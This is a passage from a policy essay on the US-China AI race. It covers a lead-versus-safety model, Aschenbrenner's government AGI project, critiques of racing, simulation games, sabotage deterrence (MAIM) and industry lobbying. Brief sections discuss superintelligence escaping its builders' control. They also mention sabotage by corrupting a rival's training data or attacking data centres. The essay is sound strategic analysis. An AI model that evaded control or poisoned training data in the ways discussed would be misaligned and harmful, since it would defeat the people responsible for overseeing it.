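Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8, lab B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake it only by choosing safety just below s − 0.2, which gives B an expected value of about s − 0.2. If B lets A win, B's expected value is s × (1 − 0.5), or 0.5s. B is therefore better off overtaking A whenever s − 0.2 is greater than 0.5s, which happens when s is above 0.4. So the highest safety level A can choose and still win is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

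The same reasoning gives a general rule. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| A's lead over B | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Nobody knows how to measure capability or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are useful for their pattern, not as forecasts. With enmity held constant, a longer lead makes the leader safer, which supports Anthropic's claim. But if the United States doubled its lead in a way that also doubled the enmity between the two sides, the model predicts that it would be no safer.

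More surprisingly, disaster is more likely when teams know something about their capabilities than when they know nothing. For two teams with μ equal to 1 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities they might have, is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and about 67% if each knows only its own or both know both. With enmity at 0.5, the chance is 0% if they know neither, about 56% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. This is because a team that knows its rival is close behind will cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can consider only the average benefit of doing so. Constant public comparisons of American and Chinese models may therefore add to the danger when the gap is small. When the gap is large, though, the leader can relax only if it knows that.

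Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With full information and enmity at 1, the risk is about 83% for five teams, compared with 67% for two. Anthropic itself added a team. The race to the top is an argument that Anthropic's influence on the other teams outweighs this added risk, but the model doesn't include such influence.

### Who would spend the lead?

The model also assumes that the leading team gains nothing by winning early or by a wide margin, so the team uses its whole lead for safety. This assumption matters more than the model's results about how much safety a lead allows, because a real leader could use the same lead to make money, build military systems or get further ahead.

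Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls spending a lead in this way "burning" it. He would prefer a long global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stop just before superintelligence and use their most advanced models for alignment research until a careless rival is about to overtake them. He calls this dangerous but struggles to think of a better plan for a world that cannot agree to stop. The plan works only if these companies are well ahead, good at alignment research, and certain to stop at that point.

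Anthropic's new RSP contains a promise of this kind, to delay if the company has a clear lead. The promise may never apply. Based on Anthropic's current position, CA23 predicts that the company will have less than a month available for delay.

A longer national lead would not solve this problem, because the companies closest to an American leader are often American too. Suppose the Chinese lab in the example has a capability of only 0.4, but lab A also has an American competitor at 0.75. A is 0.4 ahead of the Chinese lab but only 0.05 ahead of the American one. With enmity at 0.5, A's safety falls to 0.1, the same as if China had no AI. American labs may mind each other's success less than China's, which would help, but they compete for the same customers, staff and investors. A national lead makes the country safer only if something, such as a law, requires all its leading companies to use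 that lead for safety. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, so he does not rely on the lead alone.

*2028* doesn't explain how much of the 12-to-24-month lead companies should spend on safety. In its good scenario, American labs keep releasing much more capable models in 2028, and their lead is still growing. A lead would normally shrink if a country were spending it on safety.

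### How the lead looks from Beijing

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to make itself safer frighten another state, whose response leaves both in more danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

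A Chinese official who read Amodei's comparison would learn that an American coalition hoped to make China's army resemble medieval swordsmen. *2028* quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos by writing that "the other side has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic presents this as a sign of how far ahead American AI was, but it is also a sign of fear, and frightened governments do not usually slow down.

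The most direct reply is that without enough compute, China would remain behind even if fear made its leaders badly want to catch up. In the model's terms, the controls would lengthen the lead by more than they raised enmity. Anthropic could add that China already wants to lead in AI and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, so American restraint might not calm it. The coalition would also be open to new members, so its opponents could join it instead of fighting it.

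These are reasonable answers, but China could respond in ways that need few chips. It could steal models, sabotage data centres, or threaten the factories in Taiwan that make the most advanced chips. A public plan to use 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" also gives China a reason to act before the gap widens. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous, but a lab that abandoned its precautions to catch up could cause a disaster while still behind. The offer to join the coalition would be more reassuring if China could believe it would have a real say. As Amodei describes the offer, China's government would first have to give up forms of repression it relies on.

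The claim about talks is the weakest part of the paper's case. A country with a large lead can offer and threaten more, but it also has less need for an agreement, and the country behind may fear that any agreement will keep it there. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. One case can't settle the question, and verification had also improved by 1972. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded. Anthropic had estimated the American lead at several months that May, so the two governments could evidently make some progress without the large lead it recommended.

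### Ahead in what?

Bauschard also objects that "leading in AI" has no clear meaning. He asks which capabilities count, how far ahead a country must be and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly objects that American policy came to assume China would gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first.

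*2028* answers some of this. It divides the competition into the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence as the most important but says China could make up for weaker models by using them sooner and more widely. It also explains that a government with first access to a model like Mythos could use that lead to break into systems before anyone had repaired them.

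However, it does not explain how to measure a lead in months, and the length of the lead can vary by task. In October 2026 Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class. China could be eight months behind in one skill, two years behind in another and ahead in factory robots. An advocate could choose whichever figure made the lead look too small.

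Anthropic's RSP says that if the company has a clear lead, it must delay until it can argue that its AI is safe, but it doesn't say how many months ahead the company must be for the lead to count as clear. The company's paper *2028* gives a number for the country's lead, but doesn't say what the United States would have to do differently once it reached that number.

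## A national project to build superintelligence before China

Anthropic wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, while Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of building superintelligence. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside it. He therefore stood to gain if investors came to share his forecasts, although someone who sincerely believed them might also start such a fund.

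Aschenbrenner argues that AI will soon automate AI research, that the resulting superintelligence will give its owner military dominance, and that the government will have to run the project. He adds that only a long American lead would leave enough time for safety.

### From automated research to military dominance

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner predicts that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. He estimates that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. Human researchers were making algorithms about three times as efficient each year, a pace that would multiply efficiency by about 100,000 over ten years. He thinks automated researchers could probably achieve the same gain in less than one year.

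He does not assume that a million times more research effort would bring progress a million times faster, because automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of computers to test their ideas. He expects them to use those computers at least ten times better than human researchers do, because they could spend the equivalent of months checking an experiment for bugs before running it. He concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could delay progress by a couple of years. The best objection he reports came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers add so little to the frontier labs' progress if extra effort matters so much. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, thought the assumptions behind the 2027 date needed more scrutiny.

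In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. This is a good record, but it doesn't yet test the claim that automated researchers could do ten years' work in one year.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage of superintelligence to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks such a lead could even be enough to defeat a nuclear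 power, because better sensors would find its submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is evidence only about conventional war. To remove a nuclear deterrent, an attacker would have to disable almost every warhead on the first attempt, against an enemy that had probably seen the danger coming. It would also have to manufacture the drones and interceptors. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow things down. His evidence is thinnest on nuclear deterrence, which matters most to the decisive-lead premise.

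He believes China could compete by building faster and stealing what it lacks. In ten years, China added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has, and he considers American labs so insecure that Chinese spies could steal their algorithms or finished models. But he writes about what China's leaders will do "if and when" they wake up to AGI, and says he does not know their intentions. Like the American scientists of 1942, he has better evidence of what the rival could do than of what it is doing. He writes much more about how the Communist Party treats people, including the camps for Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms. He fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robot police would never rebel.

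### "The Project"

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

He argues that companies cannot do this alone because they could not keep out Chinese spies and commercial competition would push them to skip precautions. He also thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He writes that AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He would rather rely on courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained governments for centuries.

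This is a serious objection to any company that wants to win the race for itself, but automation could weaken the restraints on a government too. Aschenbrenner notes that AI would already have replaced most of the staff who might resist a chief executive's coup, and a president with an automated army could do without generals too. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials and that allied democracies could provide some checks, but he says hardly anyone had worked out what a sane chain of command would look like. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) takes up part of that work, with chapters on security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

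The researchers would lose some of their power to object. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Joseph Rotblat was able to leave Los Alamos, and OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated partly because they could quit.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive", meaning that the project will happen whether anyone likes it or not. But he also calls the project the only sane option, and reasons that if it is inevitable, the government should start early. He thus uses the forecast as a reason to help make it come true. Someone who doubts the forecast needs a separate argument that the project would be good, and Aschenbrenner is less sure of that because he isn't confident that the government would be competent.

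### The lead and the offer to China

Aschenbrenner thinks a close race would be disastrous for safety because the United States, with a lead of only two months, would rush ahead for fear of China. With a two-year lead, he argues, it could use part of the lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment or giving much of its compute to alignment research. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a longer lead can also make the leader safer if the leader uses it this way.

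He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because, if a lead of a few months could decide everything, each side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would expect the other to do the same. He would instead offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would accept limits on its own AI.

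The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer is a problem. In another footnote, he acknowledges that countries will have a big incentive to disable their enemies' computing clusters before anyone gains an irreversible lead. That incentive would be strongest as an American victory became likely, but the offer would come only at the end of that period. China would also have to trust a promise it could no longer punish the United States for breaking.

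### The Commission's proposal

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, endorsed the idea on 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the Commission's annual report contained 32 recommendations. The top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The recommendation came from the Commission, not from Congress as that headline suggests, and Congress did not have to follow it.

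By May 2026 little had come of the plan. Dubach found no merger of the labs, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. The government had not set up such a project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence. It had also loosened export controls, which Aschenbrenner wanted tightened. The technology had advanced roughly as he expected, but the government project he thought would follow had not begun. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so his political forecast could still come true.

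### Three dangers that follow from the racers' own beliefs

A month after the Commission's report, Katzke and Futerman answered both proposals in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then ask what a race would be like under those assumptions.

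War is the earliest danger. If Chinese leaders believed what American racers believe, they would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might seem less dangerous to them than waiting. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
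- The United States might hide its project. But the buildings, the power they use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- China might hold off because it expected to win. But the race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the project's work, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. It might still hold back for fear of American nuclear retaliation. But the more firmly people expect superintelligence to give the United States a decisive advantage, the more they should worry about a Chinese strike.

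The next danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' assumptions make loss of control more damaging and also more likely, because those assumptions imply very fast progress, which leaves little time for safety work. They do not estimate how likely it is.

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could end democracy at home. A company, project leader or part of the security services that controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman want the system to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a good soldier should, but they doubt that a fast and secret project would leave time for the public to help decide the system's principles.

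Their argument is weaker against a milder version of the decisive-lead premise. If a lead brings wealth and influence but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, China has much less reason to start a war over it.

### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

A racer can reply that holding back does not remove these dangers if China goes ahead anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, and its government sees a 10% chance of losing control of it if the country goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will build one if the country holds back. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, since either would leave the country at another's mercy. Building therefore carries half the risk of waiting, so the government builds.

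The result depends heavily on treating those two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose the government cared only about human survival, and China had a 30% chance of losing control of whatever it built. The risk from waiting would be 20% × 30%, or 6%, which is lower than the 10% risk from building. Waiting would be safer as long as China's chance of losing control was below 50%.

Looking back on the worry that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that he set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

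The example also leaves out the risk of a war during the race, because it begins at the race's end. If that risk is w, and a war is as bad as loss of control, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − w) × 0.9. If w is more than about 11%, this is lower than the 80% chance of safety from never racing, and even a government that feared Chinese control as much as extinction should have stayed out of the race.

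Finally, an agreement could lower China's 20% chance of building superintelligence. If that chance fell below 10%, the United States would be safer waiting, even under the example's other assumptions.

### The trust dilemma

People who think such an agreement is hopeless often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both sides therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race.

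They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, but two of its entries seem to be the wrong way round. By convention, the first number in each pair belongs to the player who chooses the row. Read like this, their table gives a country 2 for holding back while its rival races, and only 1 for racing too. It should therefore hold back whatever the rival does, which contradicts their text. Swapping the numbers in those two pairs produces the game they describe. Here the first number is America's payoff and the second is China's:

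| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 for holding back and 2 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

Let p be the chance that China holds back. On average, holding back gives the United States 10p. Racing gives it 2p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably cheat. Katzke and Futerman conclude that methods of checking for cheating could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

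That conclusion depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it is instead worth T, where T is less than 10, holding back is better when p is above 1 ÷ (11 − T).

| Value of racing alone | Chance of Chinese restraint above which the US should hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | None: the US should always race |

If racing while the other side holds back is worth more to each country than mutual restraint, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman place a low value on racing alone because they think the winner would probably face war, an uncontrollable AI or the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner would value it much more highly because he thinks an American victory is the best protection for freedom. Game theory cannot settle this disagreement about how dangerous winning would be.

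The decision also depends on how much a country loses if it holds back while its rival races. In the table, it ends up only one point worse off than if both had raced. If a government rated that outcome at −10 instead of 0, with the other numbers unchanged, it should hold back only if p was above 11/19, or about 58%. Aschenbrenner objects to treaties for a similar reason. He notes that the arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a hidden head start of a few months could bring total dominance, inspectors would need to be much more reliable.

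Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think that superintelligence projects could be inspected. Countries often reject inspections because the inspectors might discover other military secrets, and AI in general is hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses look alike. But a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a country could keep them separate from the computers its army relies on. They admit that inspection would become harder if better algorithms allowed a much smaller project to succeed, or if developers could spread the training over many sites.

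They also expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because fear of a war would discourage cheating. So their peaceful alternative relies partly on the same danger they gave as a reason not to race.

### Simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about how people behave in this situation. The researchers ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024.

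Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a competitor, and divides its research effort between projects. It can keep either choice secret, and all the teams commit before they learn what the others have done. A facilitator works out the results from each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. At the end, a dice roll usually helps decide whether the most advanced AI is safe.

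In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually broke the agreement. The companies talked a great deal about safety to the governments but often neglected it in private. No team delayed the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Games often ended better when players paused before reaching AGI.

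The attacks support Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, and the broken agreements support Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties. The refusal to delay counts against his plan to use a lead for safety. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn, so a slight lead did not reliably bring dominance.

These results are suggestive at best. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already had some interest in AI, and many knew its risks well, which makes their refusal to delay more striking. But a game lasts only a few hours, and players who cheat on the last turn don't have to live with the consequences.

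The games are even weaker evidence about China. Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the American government, and the facilitators gradually became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if a treaty protected Western countries' independence. But most sessions took place in Britain, the United States and Europe, so these results mainly show how Western players imagine China's leaders.

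### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the Commission's plan. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They picture the project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily spot and missiles could destroy, staffed partly by Chinese nationals because so many of the best researchers are Chinese. The three don't believe China would let the project succeed without responding. They have no more faith in a voluntary pause, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it.

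Instead, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project. Its rivals might begin by spying on it. Then they could secretly corrupt its training data, perhaps through an employee they had blackmailed, or openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they urge governments to improve their cyberattacks to avoid it.

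They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because nobody can properly protect a giant data centre. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

The threat of sabotage could make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each government and racing alone is worth 12, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If rivals could ruin a lone racer's project half the time and leave it with nothing, racing alone would be worth 6 on average. A government that would have ignored a treaty might then hold back out of self-interest. This is the best argument for MAIM, but it works only if the threat is believable and rivals can tell when to carry it out.

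History gives mixed evidence on whether the threat is believable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A country that expected its rival to hesitate similarly might go ahead despite the threat.

A government could find it even harder to know when to act. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a government to judge an unfinished research project from intelligence reports. A mistake like the American one about Germany in 1942 could now lead a government to attack a data centre that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres far from cities. They think the threat of sabotage would give countries leverage to demand inspections.

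*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two further objections. First, AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and chips, and it is hard to see how sabotaging particular projects would stop those advances. Second, if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI also replied in April 2025 with *Refining MAIM: Identifying Changes Required to Meet Conditions for Deterrence*, listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The subtitle implies that the original proposal did not yet meet those conditions.

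Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to be temporary. They hope that AI will make countries richer and relations calmer, until the major powers can let AI systems improve themselves slowly under joint supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed way to share the benefits. Superintelligence would then come from cooperation of a kind that Aschenbrenner considers fanciful before an American victory. The powers would have to negotiate this cooperation after years of spying on one another's laboratories and preparing to sabotage them.

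## "Beating China" as an argument in Washington

A national project to build superintelligence makes the most sense if China is trying to build it too. Executives and politicians in Washington have talked for years as if it were. They have said the United States must beat China when arguing for military contracts, looser regulation, limits on chip sales to China and, more recently, for allowing those sales.

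The fullest account of this lobbying is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. It presents one side's case, because much of it comes from a forthcoming paper by Liu, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who has criticised talk of an AI race since 2017.

Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that Liu believes helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China. It also paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.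 Liu is criticising a story that the article's funder helped to spread, so loyalty to the funder is unlikely to have biased the article on this point.

### From facial recognition to chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal was about privacy and did not involve China, but Zuckerberg told senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

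Defence contractors also cited China when asking for more public spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Between 2021 and 2024, the Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, which sells software to armies, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

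In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt and with many members from the industry, reported that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, traces some of the thinking behind the controls to researchers who wanted to limit access to compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China. Liu, citing WIRED, names three people who worked on the controls, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who is now Anthropic's head of national security policy. After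 ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

### The case against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

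The argument appealed to both parties. Abiri reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China, and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), Trump rescinded Biden's basic safety reporting requirements soon after taking office, and six months later published an AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", that called for removing barriers to innovation.

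OpenAI had sent the administration suggestions for that plan. Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China in them, at least one in support of each proposal. OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to let companies train on copyrighted work. The copyright argument has some basis, since American models could fall behind if Chinese developers trained on books that American developers had to leave out. But OpenAI would have wanted free training data even if China had no AI industry.

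In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta had funded a separate group whose ads warned of a race with China. That group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

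### Withhold the chips or sell them?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order on AI. Dario Amodei concluded that the United States should keep its export controls on chips and perhaps strengthen them. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

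These positions assume different definitions of winning. If AGI is near and its first owner will dominate everyone else, each advanced chip sold to China helps a dangerous rival. Some of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was near. Sacks thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, so he preferred Chinese AI to use American chips rather than push China into making its own.

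Export policy then moved back and forth. The administration banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how it soon decided to allow them again, angering many national security experts in the same summer that it published "Winning the Race". The administration later allowed exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

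Each company's view of China matches its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that want them. Anthropic could still be right. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, a podcast episode hosted by Hass (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, says the export controls do limit Chinese labs' compute and slow their progress. Another guest, the former White House official R. David Edelman, said the race looked to him more like "a rationalization of policy" in the United States and more like part of the political and economic system in China.

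### "I've heard things"

Altman had used the Chinese threat to ask for money long before OpenAI's submission. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that he met US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017, told them about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When they pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings. After one, he told an official that he would send evidence, but he never did. Mowshowitz quotes this account in *OpenAI #16*.

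One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no sign of the project. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way.

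The official's quoted words do not establish that Altman made the whole thing up, as Landymore takes them to mean, because a person can use a rumour as a sales pitch and also believe it. China published its national AI plan that same summer, and Altman may have heard an exaggerated version of it. But he made a specific claim about a secret foreign programme, asked for billions because of it, and had no evidence to give officials when they asked. Einstein and Szilard had been much more open with Roosevelt about how little they knew, and had asked for much less.

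In the same year, Brockman considered a fundraising scheme that staff called the "countries plan". OpenAI would play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because not doing so would be dangerous. The company's ethics adviser, Page Hedley, was appalled that colleagues were discussing a sale to Putin. Brockman says he was not serious, though executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

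If this account is right, OpenAI's leaders were warning American officials about a Chinese AGI project while discussing whether to offer their own technology to China. That makes it hard to believe they were very frightened of Chinese AGI at the time.

### What China's government is doing

The 2017 claim was unsupported, but China might have started racing since. Liu looks for signs of this in the government's plans and spending. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It promotes using AI throughout the economy, partly to boost growth and partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, but commits to none of them. Liu thinks a serious national AGI effort would require the state to gather the country's compute into one place, which it has not done.

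Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Liu that Party leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. He thinks their view of AI is about as practical as it was six years ago. Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not reach it.

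Funding figures support the same conclusion. The Chinese lab Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan cites estimates that American companies will spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027. But China's lower spending may reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says part of the reason for China's strategy is that its labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. China does have strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers, which help it put AI to use.

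This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a country that lacks the means to race might start once it has them. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the security analyst Lindsay Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem was bans on advanced chips, and had never been money.

Published plans also cannot rule out a secret decision to race. In 1942 American scientists knew what Germany could do and assumed that it was trying to build an atomic bomb. Critics of the race story could make the opposite mistake by assuming that a government is not racing because its official documents don't say so. But a project on the scale of OpenAI's or Google's would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

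### What Chinese labs are doing

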